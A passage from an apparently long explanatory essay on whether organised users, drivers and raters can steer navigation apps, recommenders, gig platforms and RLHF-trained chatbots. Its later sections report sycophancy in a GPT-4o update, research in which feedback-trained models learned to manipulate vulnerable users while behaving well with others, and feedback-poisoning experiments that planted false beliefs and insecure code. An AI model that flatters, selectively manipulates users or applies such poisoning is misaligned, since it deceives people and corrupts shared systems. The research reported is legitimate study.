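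On some services, a majority of the phones on a road may not be enough to create false congestion. In Weckert's account, one car at normal speed cancelled the effect of 99 phones. Under the formula for Waze, that car would have had almost no effect. Google Maps may have treated a freely moving car as proof that the road was clear, because slow phones can belong to pedestrians. When Wang and colleagues ran their tests, false incidents on Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later but false congestion did not, so the two services were not sharing all their traffic data.

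Waze may have changed its calculation since then. The formula is mainly useful for showing why α has to be measured on one stretch of road over a few minutes, as with the twenty drivers in Cape Coral.

### Checking which phones are near each other

Both teams proposed ways to exclude simulated vehicles. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested verifying phone numbers and comparing a phone's reported position with the mobile network's record of its location. They considered this the most secure option, although network operators might charge for it.

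Wang and colleagues designed a defence that did not need the operators. When two Waze users came close to each other, the app would occasionally have one phone check that it could detect the other's Wi-Fi signal. Over time, these encounters would link real drivers into a large network. A simulated vehicle can't physically come near other drivers, so it could connect to that network only through a real phone that its owner carried around.

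An existing algorithm, SybilRank, would then search for groups with few links to everyone else. It starts from a few trusted points, such as known public Wi-Fi hotspots, and spreads trust along the links. Little of that trust would reach a large group of simulated vehicles connected through a single phone.

The researchers tested the Wi-Fi check with two cars on a highway at about 65 mph. It worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. They tested the rest of the defence only in simulation, with 10,000 invented honest users. The table shows how well that part separated the honest users from simulated vehicles, again measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

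| Simulated vehicles | Real phones linking them to other drivers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | More than 0.98 |
| 1,000 | At least 500 | 0.5 |

An attacker would therefore need to take hundreds of phones on the road to hide 1,000 simulated vehicles, which would make a large attack much more expensive. But the defence was weaker against small groups, and the Technion jam took only 15 vehicles.

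The simulated network may also be more regular than a real one. Wang and colleagues had no suitable public records of people's movements, so they generated encounters from a general model and warned that the figures could differ between cities. Drivers in remote areas might have few links and look suspicious. The researchers did not test the system on Waze's users.

Even if the defence worked perfectly, it would check only whether phones were real. It would accept data from residents who drove slowly down their own street, and from Weckert's cart, because he used real phones in a real place. It would distinguish organised neighbours from one person imitating a crowd with fake phones, but it could not determine whether the neighbours represented the traffic fairly.

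In April 2016, Waze changed its app to send location data only while someone was driving. Wang and colleagues welcomed the change mainly because they had also shown that outsiders could track Waze users. They said there was still no practical solution to the problem of simulated devices.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one has published measurements of a residents' campaign against a navigation map, either from the original disputes or from recent years. A useful study would count cars on the target street and on similar streets before, during and after the campaign, and record which routes the app recommended. Without the comparison streets, researchers could credit the campaign for a drop in traffic caused by the end of nearby roadworks.

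Current safeguards focus on reports. Waze shows the reporter's username to other drivers and advises people to report no more than once a minute. If it suspects someone of excessive reporting, it blocks them for 24 hours the first time, 7 days the second and 30 days the third. Google Maps asks drivers who approach an incident whether it is still there. It can also hide new reports from an account that sends too many, according to Fakti.bg's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents*. These rules would quickly stop someone who posted repeatedly, as Connor did, but they show little about how either company checks the speeds it receives from phones.

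The safeguards can also fail. Google Maps normally removes an incident if nobody confirms it, but in October 2026 old reports remained visible for hours or days in parts of the American Midwest (McNeal, 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*). Some areas had dozens of crash icons on clear roads. Neither McNeal nor Fakti.bg reported that traffic moved to other streets, in contrast to the false closures in Scotland. This fits the earlier finding that incident reports affect routes much less than closures do, though nobody appears to have measured traffic during the fault.

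Recent complaints about navigation apps have mostly led to other kinds of action. In Piscataway, New Jersey, residents put up signs after commuters had cut through their neighbourhood for about two years. State officials had contacted companies such as Waze without success. The police added more signs and planned rumble strips, while the mayor considered banning some left turns, according to CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*. These measures resemble the plan to slow streets in Leonia.

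Honest corrections don't always work either. In WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’*, a farmer in Wingate, North Carolina, said neighbours had repeatedly tried to get a private dead-end road removed from navigation routes. An ambulance had followed directions onto the road and couldn't get through. The station confirmed that Google Maps was still sending drivers that way.

Residents of an Atlanta neighbourhood had more success with a different learned system in 2026, when empty Waymo self-driving cars kept circling their cul-de-sacs. One neighbour put a children-at-play sign in the road, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn around (Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs*). Waymo later said it had fixed the routing. By then residents had also complained to the company, a council member and the state, and television news had covered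 the story, so something other than the sign may have persuaded Waymo to act.

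## Have campaigns moved live recommenders and work platforms?

Researchers could create a false traffic jam on navigation maps and time how long it lasted, but there have been few such tests on recommenders and work platforms. Experiments show that individuals deliberately try to shape their recommendations, and audits of YouTube show that its recommendations can respond. Most evidence about organised groups comes from gig workers, and much of it is self-reported.

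### Listeners who train their recommender

Companies usually assume that people press "like" on a song because they enjoy it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also use likes and skips to influence what they hear later.

In their model, a naive user responds to each item *Z*ₜ with the behaviour *B*ₜ that she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic user thinks about all *T* items she expects to see and chooses her behaviour to maximise:

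E[U(*Z*₁, *B*₁) + U(*Z*₂, *B*₂) + … + U(*Z*_T, *B*_T)]

Here U is her enjoyment, and E is the average over what she believes the algorithm might show her. A naive user who enjoys a cat video watches it to the end, but a strategic user might skip it because she doesn't want a feed full of cats.

The researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others it would give more weight to listening time, and told the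 rest nothing. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences between groups had to come from what people believed.

People who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people who thought listening time did. The promise of personal recommendations also had a large effect. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

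Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that participants told about listening time, whose instructions didn't mention likes, gave fewer likes than those told nothing. The promise of recommendations also led people to click more on the player's other controls, which no instructions mentioned.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. One had given a thumbs-up to a song he hated because he wanted to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

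The experiment shows that people change the data they supply, but because the songs were random, it can't show whether a recommender would have responded. The participants also acted alone. One sentence about how an algorithm works was enough to change people's behaviour, which is useful for an organiser to know.

### Does YouTube respond?

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls for rejecting videos, using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommendation. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos to each group that were similar to the ones they had rejected.

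"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Dislikes prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

A later audit reached a very different result for YouTube's "Not interested" button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing the button repeatedly removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the home page. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

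The results probably differ because the automated accounts had short histories and repeatedly rejected the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of other activity and kept watching whatever they liked. A person who rejects one video should therefore expect a smaller effect than 88%.

Both audits compared recommendations with and without the feedback, which no study of a live campaign has done. But they measured only changes to a user's own recommendations, so they don't show that a group can change what people outside it see. The simulated playlist campaign did show this.

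Pop fans try to influence the algorithms of live services. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) examines fans agreeing on a theory of how a platform's algorithm works, turning it into instructions, and coordinating across platforms and countries. Their clearest successes involve charts. In March 2022, the Brazilian singer Anitta reached the top of Spotify's global chart after her fans organised repeated listening. But a chart counts plays, so repeated listening raises a song's position whether or not any recommender has learned to suggest it. The song had also inspired a popular dance on TikTok, which would have brought in listeners from outside the campaign.

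### Couriers who decline low offers

Gig workers have a more direct way to influence a platform, because its software has to find someone for each job. In October 2019, two drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow for drivers on the delivery app DoorDash. They had noticed that when one driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more money. They asked members to decline every order that paid less than $7, when the minimum was $3.

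The DoorDash drivers' online forum had 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), though nobody knows how many followed the rule. Members said they had already raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect.

The most specific figures come from an experiment run by drivers, in which two groups each worked for just over nine hours. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported the experiment from a gig worker's blog.

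| | Accepted every order | Declined low-paying orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay per hour | $12.41 | $21.15 |
| Gross pay per mile | $0.68 | $1.26 |
| Approximate pay per hour after driving costs | $1.90 | $11.50 |

The last row subtracts 57.5 cents a mile, the US tax allowance that #DeclineNow used to set its rates. On these figures, the benefit of being selective was much larger after mileage costs than in gross pay.

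But the experiment tested whether drivers earn more by choosing better orders, not whether DoorDash raised its offers. The selective drivers could have earned more just by leaving the worst orders to others, which wouldn't work if every driver did it. Vice does not report how many drivers took part or how they were divided into groups. A test of the campaign itself would compare DoorDash's offers for similar deliveries before and after the campaign began, in towns where it had many members and towns where it had few.

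Selective drivers can also spend a lot of time waiting. Mission Local (2022) followed a San Francisco driver who rejected orders paying less than $2 a mile. By 1:32 p.m. he had earned $30.63 from three deliveries, and he wondered whether the app wasn't sending him orders because he had declined others. His case can't show whether that was the reason, and he may have had no connection to #DeclineNow.

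There is some direct evidence that refusing a job raises the offer. James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers' rights, reported in 2023 that the delivery company Deliveroo raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. This is again a participant's own account, and few couriers could give up 90 minutes for an extra £3.16.

DoorDash told Bloomberg News that drivers could always decline orders but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries. It gave "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70% of their offers. Levy accepted about 1%. The company also hid part of large tips because, it told NPR, many drivers would otherwise repeatedly decline deliveries. Drivers told NPR that the lowest base pay had fallen from $3 to about $2. If they were right, the campaign did not prevent that cut, although individual offers may still have risen after drivers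 declined them.

Levy and Kanelopoulos also had trouble keeping drivers united. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one moderator said she had suspended hundreds before she left over the group's toxic atmosphere. Critics pointed out that costs and pay differ between regions. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that DoorDash paid bonuses to attract new drivers, who wouldn't know about the campaign and would accept the low offers.

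### When declining pays

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built a mathematical model of the campaign. DoorDash offers each order to a random idle driver at a base pay *r*. If the driver declines, it raises the pay by δ and offers the order to a random idle driver again, who could be the same person. Members of the collective hold out for τ, and everyone else accepts any offer. Members therefore have to decline an order *Z* times before one of them accepts it:

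*Z* = (τ − *r*)/δ

If members make up a share *q* of the idle drivers, the chance that one of them ends up with the order is *q* to the power *Z* + 1. The researchers assumed a base pay of $4, a target of $7 and increases of 25 cents, so *Z* is 12. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Members' share of idle drivers | Chance that a member delivers the order | Average pay if a non-member delivers it |
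|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | $4.25 |
| 75% | 2.4% | $4.67 |
| 90% | 25% | $5.14 |

When many drivers are idle, members make most of the effort to raise pay, but the higher pay goes to other drivers. Even if nine in ten idle drivers are members, a non-member takes the order three-quarters of the time.

The result is different when drivers are scarce. If everyone else is busy, a driver who declines an order gets the next offer too, and can keep declining until the pay reaches $7. In the model, each driver then makes two deliveries an hour, so members earn $6 an hour more than non-members. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign, so they have a good reason to join.

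Members of a large collective can create this scarcity by working in shifts. Suppose an area has 100 drivers but only enough orders to keep 30 busy, and 60 of the drivers belong to the collective. If the 60 split into two shifts, only 70 drivers are available at a time. Members on shift wait less for orders, but they make up 30 of the 70 drivers, or 43% instead of 60%. In simulations, shifts helped members once the collective was large enough, and the size needed was larger where there were more surplus drivers.

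In the model, a collective of any size raises the average driver's income. This result depends on the generous assumptions that DoorDash always raises its offer after a refusal, customers never cancel, and repeated refusals don't delay the food. The researchers found no published figure for the number of orders within each driver's reach, so they estimated it. When they assumed that DoorDash offered each order only to nearby drivers, smaller collectives could benefit. That is consistent with Levy's claim that a few people made a significant difference in his area, but it doesn't confirm it.

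Drivers in the #DeclineNow campaign used an existing rule that raises the pay for unwanted orders. This required no retraining of a model, and the effect on an order ended when someone accepted it. The Common Ground Workshop still lists #DeclineNow among campaigns that change how an algorithm behaves.

### Drivers who go offline together

Ride-hailing drivers have used a similar rule to raise fares. Uber and Lyft charge more when too few drivers are available for the number of passengers, which Uber calls surge pricing. In May 2019, the local television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were creating such shortages several times a night (*Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*). The station reported that between 120 and 150 drivers sometimes waited in the airport's parking lot. They switched off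 their apps together for a minute or two, waited for the fare to rise, then switched them back on and accepted rides at the higher price.

*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) describes drivers who said Uber took 35 to 40% of fares and paid them too little. One claimed that coordinating to manipulate surge pricing produced surges of $10 to $19.

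Drivers could raise fares by switching off their apps together, because surge pricing responds to a shortage of drivers, and an airport parking lot where many drivers wait for the same passengers is a good place to try it. But the drivers did this five minutes before planes landed, when demand was about to rise anyway, so some of the increase might have happened without them. Measuring their effect would require comparing fares after similar flights on nights when they left their apps on, which the news reports don't do.

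Neither Lyft nor Uber is known to have raised drivers' normal pay in response. Lyft said it could deactivate the accounts of drivers who tampered with surge prices. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that it had systems to prevent it, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Reportedly Tricking the App to Charge Riders*. WJLA later reported the same tactic in other cities. A surge lasts only as long as the shortage of drivers, so drivers had to repeat the tactic for each surge, and passengers paid the higher fares.

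### The 22-cent tip

In early 2019, the grocery delivery app Instacart counted tips towards the minimum it guaranteed workers for a job, so a larger tip could reduce what the company itself paid. Workers asked customers to tip only 22 cents in the app and give the rest in cash, which Instacart did not count towards the minimum. A worker who saw the 22-cent tip would know to expect more in cash.

Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $10, Instacart would otherwise pay $6, and the customer wants to tip $4. If the customer tips the full $4 through the app, the worker gets $10. If the customer tips 22 cents through the app and $3.78 in cash, Instacart has to add $3.78 to reach the minimum, and the worker gets $13.78 in total. Like the airport tactic, this acted directly on a payment rule and didn't depend on a model learning from the change.

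In February 2019, Instacart apologised and agreed to stop counting tips towards the minimum. This is the clearest concession among the work-platform cases, but the company was also facing critical news coverage and a lawsuit. Nobody has published a count of the 22-cent tips, so there is no way to tell how much they contributed. A later campaign, #DeleteInstacart, was a boycott in which workers asked customers to delete the app.

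### Strike calls in 2025 and 2026

Recent campaigns against technology companies have mostly asked people to stop using or paying for services. In February 2026, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, launched "Resist and Unsubscribe" to protest the Trump administration's immigration policies. He described it as "a temporary, coordinated pullback" (Fortune, 2026). The month-long campaign named ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and OpenAI, according to Gizmodo. Galloway expected the president to respond to economic pressure on the companies' executives.

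The campaign therefore used the companies to reach the government and did not ask them to change their algorithms. A count of cancelled subscriptions could show whether the campaign cost the companies money, but not whether their systems got worse, because someone who cancels can still supply data through a free account.

The campaign group Rebel Tech Alliance called for an "attention strike" on 27 November 2026, the same day as Buy Nothing Day. Its *Collective Action* page asks people to stay off X, YouTube, LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram, Amazon and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The page objects to monopolies and data harvesting but does not name a concession that would end the dispute. The group has published no turnout figure or measured result.

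A one-day strike would have little effect on a model that learns from long histories. If 5% of a platform's users, all typically active, stayed away for one day, a platform that trains on a year of activity would lose 0.05/365 of its data, or about 0.014%. But the strikers in the film simulations withdrew their entire histories. A missed day could matter more to advertisers, or to services that depend on fresh posts.

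Privacy activists in the United States have also called for open-ended data strikes, which involve deleting unused accounts and blocking trackers. Some cite the film simulations as proof that these strikes reduce advertising revenue and drive users away, though the simulations measured neither effect.

Attempts to disrupt AI training are even harder to assess. In 2023, some American fan fiction writers published irreverent stories to confuse companies collecting text for their models. Stories that are merely strange lack a common pattern for a model to learn, such as a shared trigger phrase, and a company may filter them out.

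### Three tests for a campaign

A campaign provides good evidence if someone measured normal conditions first, the system's output then changed, and the company changed its policy in the direction participants wanted. None of these campaigns meets all three criteria.

| Campaign | Baseline | Change in output | Company policy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #DeclineNow | No record of earlier offers for similar orders | Members say offers rose | No known concession | Drivers' own claims |
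| Airport log-offs | No comparison with ordinary nights | Drivers say fares rose | Lyft threatened to remove drivers | Drivers' claims in news reports |
| 22-cent tips | No count of tips or pay | None measured | Instacart stopped counting tips towards the minimum | The company's announcement |
| Resist and Unsubscribe | None known for the companies' systems | None known | No known concession | The organiser's call |
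| Attention strike | None published | None published | No known concession | The organisers' call |

The first two tests are difficult for outsiders to run because the companies hold the data. DoorDash has records of how offers changed after each refusal, and Uber has records of how many drivers had the app on before each surge. Workers could collect some of this information by pooling screenshots of their own offers, if they start before a campaign begins.

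A campaign can pass the third test without altering data. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping software seemed biased, shared examples, and publicly pressured the company until it abandoned the algorithm. The Common Ground Workshop classes this as auditing. The users' pictures gave journalists and the company evidence of the problem but did not retrain the software.

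## Can inputs change what a system optimises?

Most of the campaigns on work platforms changed one result at a time, such as the pay for a single delivery, without changing the company's objective. Whether outsiders can change the objective depends on where it comes from. A company may fix it in advance, measure it through a proxy such as watch time, or train a model to learn it from people's ratings. Ratings can alter the objective if it is learned, but no new input can alter it if it is fixed. The company decides which inputs count in all three cases.

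### Fixed objectives

A navigation app that looks for the quickest route has a fixed objective, and the plan that Kulynych and colleagues drew up for Leonia would not change it. The plan would slow the town's streets, so the quickest route would more often be the highway.

This matters when conditions change. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes, the route through town takes 8, and residents consider each passing car as bad as 5 extra minutes of driving. Speed readings can't add those 5 minutes to the app's calculation. Speed bumps that add 3 minutes keep drivers on the highway, because the town route now takes 11. But if the highway slows to 12 minutes, the app sends drivers through town again. An app that counted the harm would compare 12 minutes with 8 + 5 = 13 and choose the highway even without speed bumps.

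The same applies to the simulated bank. Ten extra loans changed which applicants its model approved, but the bank still trained the model to predict repayment as accurately as possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a default also makes the borrower poorer, which this kind of training normally ignores. Even if a collective repaid a thousand loans, the bank would not have to include that harm in what it trains the model to optimise.

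Kulynych and colleagues also count laws as inputs, and laws can do more than data can. A law that barred navigation apps from using residential streets for through traffic would apply no matter how slow the highway became. But residents would have to persuade lawmakers to pass it.

### Proxies measured from behaviour

A video service can't directly observe whether people are glad they watched something, so it may count the minutes they watch. Users can change that count by closing videos they regret opening. The service will then recommend fewer of those videos, but it will still optimise for minutes watched.

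Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe retraining in a way that makes the division clear. At each round *k*, the company replaces its model θ*ₖ* with:

θ*ₖ*₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*ₖ*))

D(θ*ₖ*) is the data people produce while the current model is running, and Risk is the average error, or loss, on that data. Users influence D, but the company chooses how to calculate the loss and uses the same calculation in every round.

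The company can also influence D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a company fits its model to people's current behaviour, from steering, in which it changes their behaviour to suit its objective. A video service, for example, can increase watch time by finding what people like or by getting them used to watching more. Retraining may settle on a model that best fits the behaviour it produces, and the company would then see no reason in the data to change it, even if people would have been happier with a different one.

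*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers chose a proxy for the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to optimise. They compared three reactions that users could give to an answer: a heart emoji called a Love reaction, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. They checked how well each reaction on a person's first day predicted whether that person would still be active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of Love reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The same rise in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. The researchers chose Love reactions partly for this reason.

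This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay. Users decided only which answers deserved a heart, while Meta decided to count hearts and to treat staying active as a sign of satisfaction.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

Language model developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's preferences to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

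People often compare two answers to the same question. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that:

Pr[a person prefers A] = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If two options, A and B, have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as likely as possible under this formula. Yandex's teacher model learns to rank tracks with the same calculation.

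Suppose 100 people compare a frank answer with a flattering one, and 60 prefer the frank answer. For a single pair, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of the ratio of votes. The table shows the effect of 30 more votes.

| Extra votes | Votes for frank answer | Votes for flattering answer | Lead of frank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 30 at random | 75 | 55 | 0.31 |
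| 30 for the flattering answer | 60 | 70 | −0.15 |

Random votes reduce the lead that non-flattering answers have over flattering ones, while votes coordinated in favour of flattery reverse it. The developer would then train the language model towards flattery, even though its own software had not changed. A reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so the new preference for flattery may affect answers to other questions.

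A shared bias can have the same effect without any coordination. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers distressed raters who work under the same conditions and so make similar errors. It argues that their bias can survive averaging over many ratings and influence the trained model. The argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in practice.

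Reward models can also fail to capture the preferences of the people who train them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on five features common in machine-written text, including flattery, length and vagueness. The models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A group could therefore change the ratings and still get an objective different from the one it intended.

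### How much the company lets ratings count

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers from Meta AI to predict which would receive a Love reaction. Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised its share to 10% of the training data, or about 100,000 examples. A group that supplied 1,000 of these would account for 1% of the positive examples while being a tiny fraction of all users.

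The group's influence on the chatbot would be smaller, because Meta also used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on judgments by people it had hired. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the researchers tried three weights for the Love reward.

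| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions in a live test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, and optimising too strongly for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The Love reward model also sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, since users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues kept hostile examples in it and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

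Ratings changed a learned objective here, but it was one of three. The company could have reduced its weight to zero whenever it liked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' ratings too much influence in an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

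According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

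People rated answers one at a time, for their own reasons and without coordinating, and OpenAI chose to train on those ratings. The vote table above shows why that could be enough to change what the system optimises. If people slightly favour flattery when they judge a single answer, the reward model will too.

Training can strengthen such a tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier findings that some forms of sycophancy increase after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and notes that researchers often can't tell whether the reward model or the training method causes the increase.

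The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

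OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change the proxy the system optimises, which only OpenAI could do.

A model trained on ratings may also learn to treat some users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

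### Can a few users' ratings change everyone's answers?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could deliberately change a model through its feedback buttons. The simulated user could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers or touch the training system. The researchers mixed this user's ratings with ordinary feedback and tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the mix, using a method that learns directly from ratings without a separate reward model. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 rated examples were manipulated.

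They then asked the model new questions, as any other user might. Some were multiple-choice, with one true and one false option, and others were open-ended. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the simulated user wanted.

| Aim | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in things that don't exist, such as an animal called a wag | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the method | Little effect |
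| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure computer code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so a rise from 5% to 51% means that the model went from usually choosing the truth to choosing at chance. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model already chose the false story a third of the time. The code result is the most worrying because it also appeared in open-ended tasks. The model had seen insecure code before, so the ratings only had to make it write such code more often.

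Getting the model to state invented facts was much harder. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the wag or the news, the model answered from what it had learned earlier, even after 2,000 manipulated examples. In a preliminary test in which 5,000 of 10,000 examples were manipulated, 16% of open-ended answers were false.

For the multiple-choice questions about financial news, the number of manipulated ratings mattered more than their share. When 100 manipulated ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. This resembles the 250-document result for backdoors. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the manipulated ones.

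The training method made a large difference. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They call the effects comparable to those in their main experiment, but the figures are much smaller.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also used DPO, and manipulated 10% of the preference pairs to make a model criticise AI whenever the subject came up. Two models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the manipulated pairs, but they gave such answers less reliably in response to new prompts.

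Together, these experiments show that ratings can change what a shared model tells other people, especially when the ratings favour something the model could already do. It is still unclear whether a few users could do this to a commercial chatbot, because Hillel and colleagues used small open models and acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't test. A company may also discard most ratings or, like Meta, give them a low weight.

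### Three tests of a lasting correction

A group that gets the answer it wanted may have corrected the objective or only one of its results. Three tests would help to tell the difference:

1. The change persists after the company retrains without the campaign's data.
2. It extends to cases the group did not touch.
3. It survives the developer's review, meaning that the people responsible for the system notice the change and keep it.

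There is a theoretical reason to expect many campaigns to fail the test of persistence. Under the conditions in which retraining settles on a single stable model, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give this bound on the distance that remains after *k* rounds:

distance after *k* rounds ≤ *q*ᵏ × starting distance

Here *q* is less than 1 and depends on how strongly people's data respond to the model. If *q* is 0.5, at most about 3% of the model's initial distance from its stable point remains after five rounds. A campaign that pushed the model away from that point and then stopped would soon have almost no effect, unless it had also changed how people normally behave. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so a campaign might have a more lasting effect on them.

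Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated a playlist campaign that got a song onto playlists outside the group. The effect was narrow, because promoting one song would not help other neglected artists. They did not retrain the model after members had removed the song, so it is unknown whether the effect would last without the campaign's data. The simulation also did not include a company reviewing the change. On this evidence, the fans changed a result of the recommender, but its task was still to predict playlists.

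In the feedback experiment, Hillel and colleagues call the change persistent because it lasted beyond the conversations that caused it. They measured it after training on the manipulated ratings, but not after a later round of training without those ratings. The change extended to new questions, though for invented facts this was mostly limited to multiple choice. A review based on general ability would probably have missed it, because scores on a standard test barely moved. But a reviewer who looked for the false claims or insecure code would presumably have removed them, so the experiment does not show that the change would survive a targeted review.

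The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update comes closer to passing. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. If it does, the correction will apply to later models and to conversations nobody complained about. But the company made this correction by changing its own rules after it saw the update's effects. More thumbs-down ratings might have made the model less agreeable, but could not have added a test to the release process.

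These tests measure whether the goal has changed, not whether the change is good. A false belief could persist and spread. A company could also reject a fair correction in review because it would cost money, so rejection is weak evidence that a group was wrong.

### Open to correction, open to corruption

If honest users can change an objective through their ratings, dishonest ones can too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formalised this argument in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They considered *k* raters with different preferences and a developer who wants the model that benefits the raters most on average. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

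They showed that existing methods are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one rater can make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about something the others don't care about. But a strategyproof method, in its worst case, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. With 50 raters, that is at most 2%.

The proof treats training as an election. A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof rule, which gives no voter a reason to misreport their preferences, must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule ignore most of what people want. A developer therefore can't make ratings fully safe from manipulation and still rely on them to find the best model in every situation.

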